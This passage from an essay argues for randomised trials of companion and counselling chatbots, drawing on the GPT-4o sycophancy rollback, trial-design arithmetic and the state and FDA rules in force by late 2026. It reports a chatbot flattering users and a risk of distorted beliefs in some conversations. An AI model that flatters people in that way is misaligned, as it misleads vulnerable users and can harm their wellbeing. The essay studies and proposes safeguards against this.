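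A large developer could easily collect that many conversations, so it could study subgroups far better than was possible in the Oxford debriefing trial, which had 17 distressed patients. To keep the groups comparable, it would have to identify vulnerable users by what they wrote before the model replied.

### Where AI differs

| | Cambridge-Somerville counselling | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 325 boys at the start | ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users |
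| First sign of a problem | About 30 years after the program ended | Within about three days |
| Withdrawal | Closed in 1945 for other reasons | Complete within about five days |

An AI company can reverse a harmful change much faster than some social programs have been stopped. OpenAI began releasing its update on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday, while some jails kept running prison visits for decades after the trials. But OpenAI could act quickly because anyone could see the flattery in the replies. A harm like the one in Tennessee's preschools, which appeared years later, would not show up in a week of monitoring.

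An error in an AI system also spreads much faster than one in a social program. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people. Bad counsellors make different mistakes with different clients, whereas a fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who asks a similar question. Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with that risk.

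Untreated people are also becoming hard to find. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT alone at a billion weekly users in 2026. Suppose a trial offers people a companion chatbot, and 90 percent of them use it, but 60 percent of the control group find a similar one for themselves. The offer then changes the behavior of only 30 percent of people. A true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as 0.06, and the trial would need about 11 times as many people to detect it. Comparing two versions of a chatbot avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

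Frequent updates also make long follow-ups difficult. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Long trials make more sense for features that persist across versions, such as memory or a flattering manner, with shorter tests for each new version.

### The case against waiting for trials

If a counselling chatbot works, requiring trials before release leaves people without its help for longer. Many of them have no therapist, and some will use a general chatbot in the meantime, which may be less safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that sell such tools, but the point is sound. Developers also learn from real use, which is how OpenAI discovered the flattery.

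Whether to wait for a trial before releasing a product depends on how long a harm would otherwise go unnoticed. If a product has a probability p of being harmful, and its monthly harm would be as large as its monthly benefit if it were good, then a trial of d months loses d months of benefit from a good product and prevents T months of harm from a harmful one, where T is the time people would otherwise take to notice the harm. Waiting is better when pT is greater than (1 − p)d. For a three-month trial, p must be above about 5 percent if the harm would take five years to notice, and above 50 percent if people would notice it within three months.

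The case for delaying release until a trial is finished is strong for products whose harms would be slow to appear or hard to see, such as AI companions for children. It is much weaker for coding assistants, whose mistakes usually come to light quickly. A developer can also release a product to a random half of the people who want it, so that only the other half have to wait, and they serve as a control group.

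### What a useful test would involve

Suppose a company wants to add long-term memory to a companion app. It could first publish a list of the harms it will look for, such as users seeing their friends less or becoming more distressed, and the smallest change in each that would matter. It could then withhold the feature from a randomly chosen 5 percent of users for a year. All users should know about the test and be able to leave it, since the company can't assume the risk is low.

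The company should contact both groups after six and twelve months, including people who have stopped using the app, because those it harmed might be the most likely to leave. It should report results separately for minors and for people who were in distress at the start. To measure rare harms such as suicide attempts, it would also need hospital records, with users' permission, and probably data from several companies.

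Outside researchers need access to the results and enough of the data to check them, because a company has an interest in finding no harm. Privacy is a serious obstacle, since these conversations are among the most personal records that exist. Sharma and colleagues used software that summarised patterns across many conversations without showing researchers the originals. Outside researchers could use similar software, although they would still have to trust whoever ran it.

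### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Those checks would address the mistake it made, but they test the model's output rather than how users fare.

California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a teenager whose parents hold ChatGPT partly responsible for his death in 2025. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess risks such as severe psychological harm before releasing a new or substantially changed version. They must also establish users' ages or protect everyone as if they were minors. Knowing users' ages would make it easier to report results for children separately.

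According to the official summary, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the assessment must include the results of "any evaluation" of each harm. The summary doesn't mention a control group. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, which is different from checking whether children are better or worse off. The audit reports sent to the state's attorney general will be confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required an annual public report on the audits, and an analysis by the California Legislature also listed a process for qualified researchers. The summary of the final law mentions neither, so the public may learn little about which products did harm.

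Other states mostly regulate how chatbots behave. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws focus on telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to crises. Disclosure alone may do little about flattery, because in one of Cheng's experiments flattering advice had about the same effect whether people thought it came from a person or an AI. From January 2027, New York will ban flattery and other features it considers unsafe in companion chatbots used by under-18s, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Cheng's experiments give some support to the ban on flattery, but their participants were adults.

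The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was still deciding what evidence to require for those that use generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea was to make some devices demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such a test could screen out incompetent products, but a chatbot could pass it and still leave patients no better off. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app maker.
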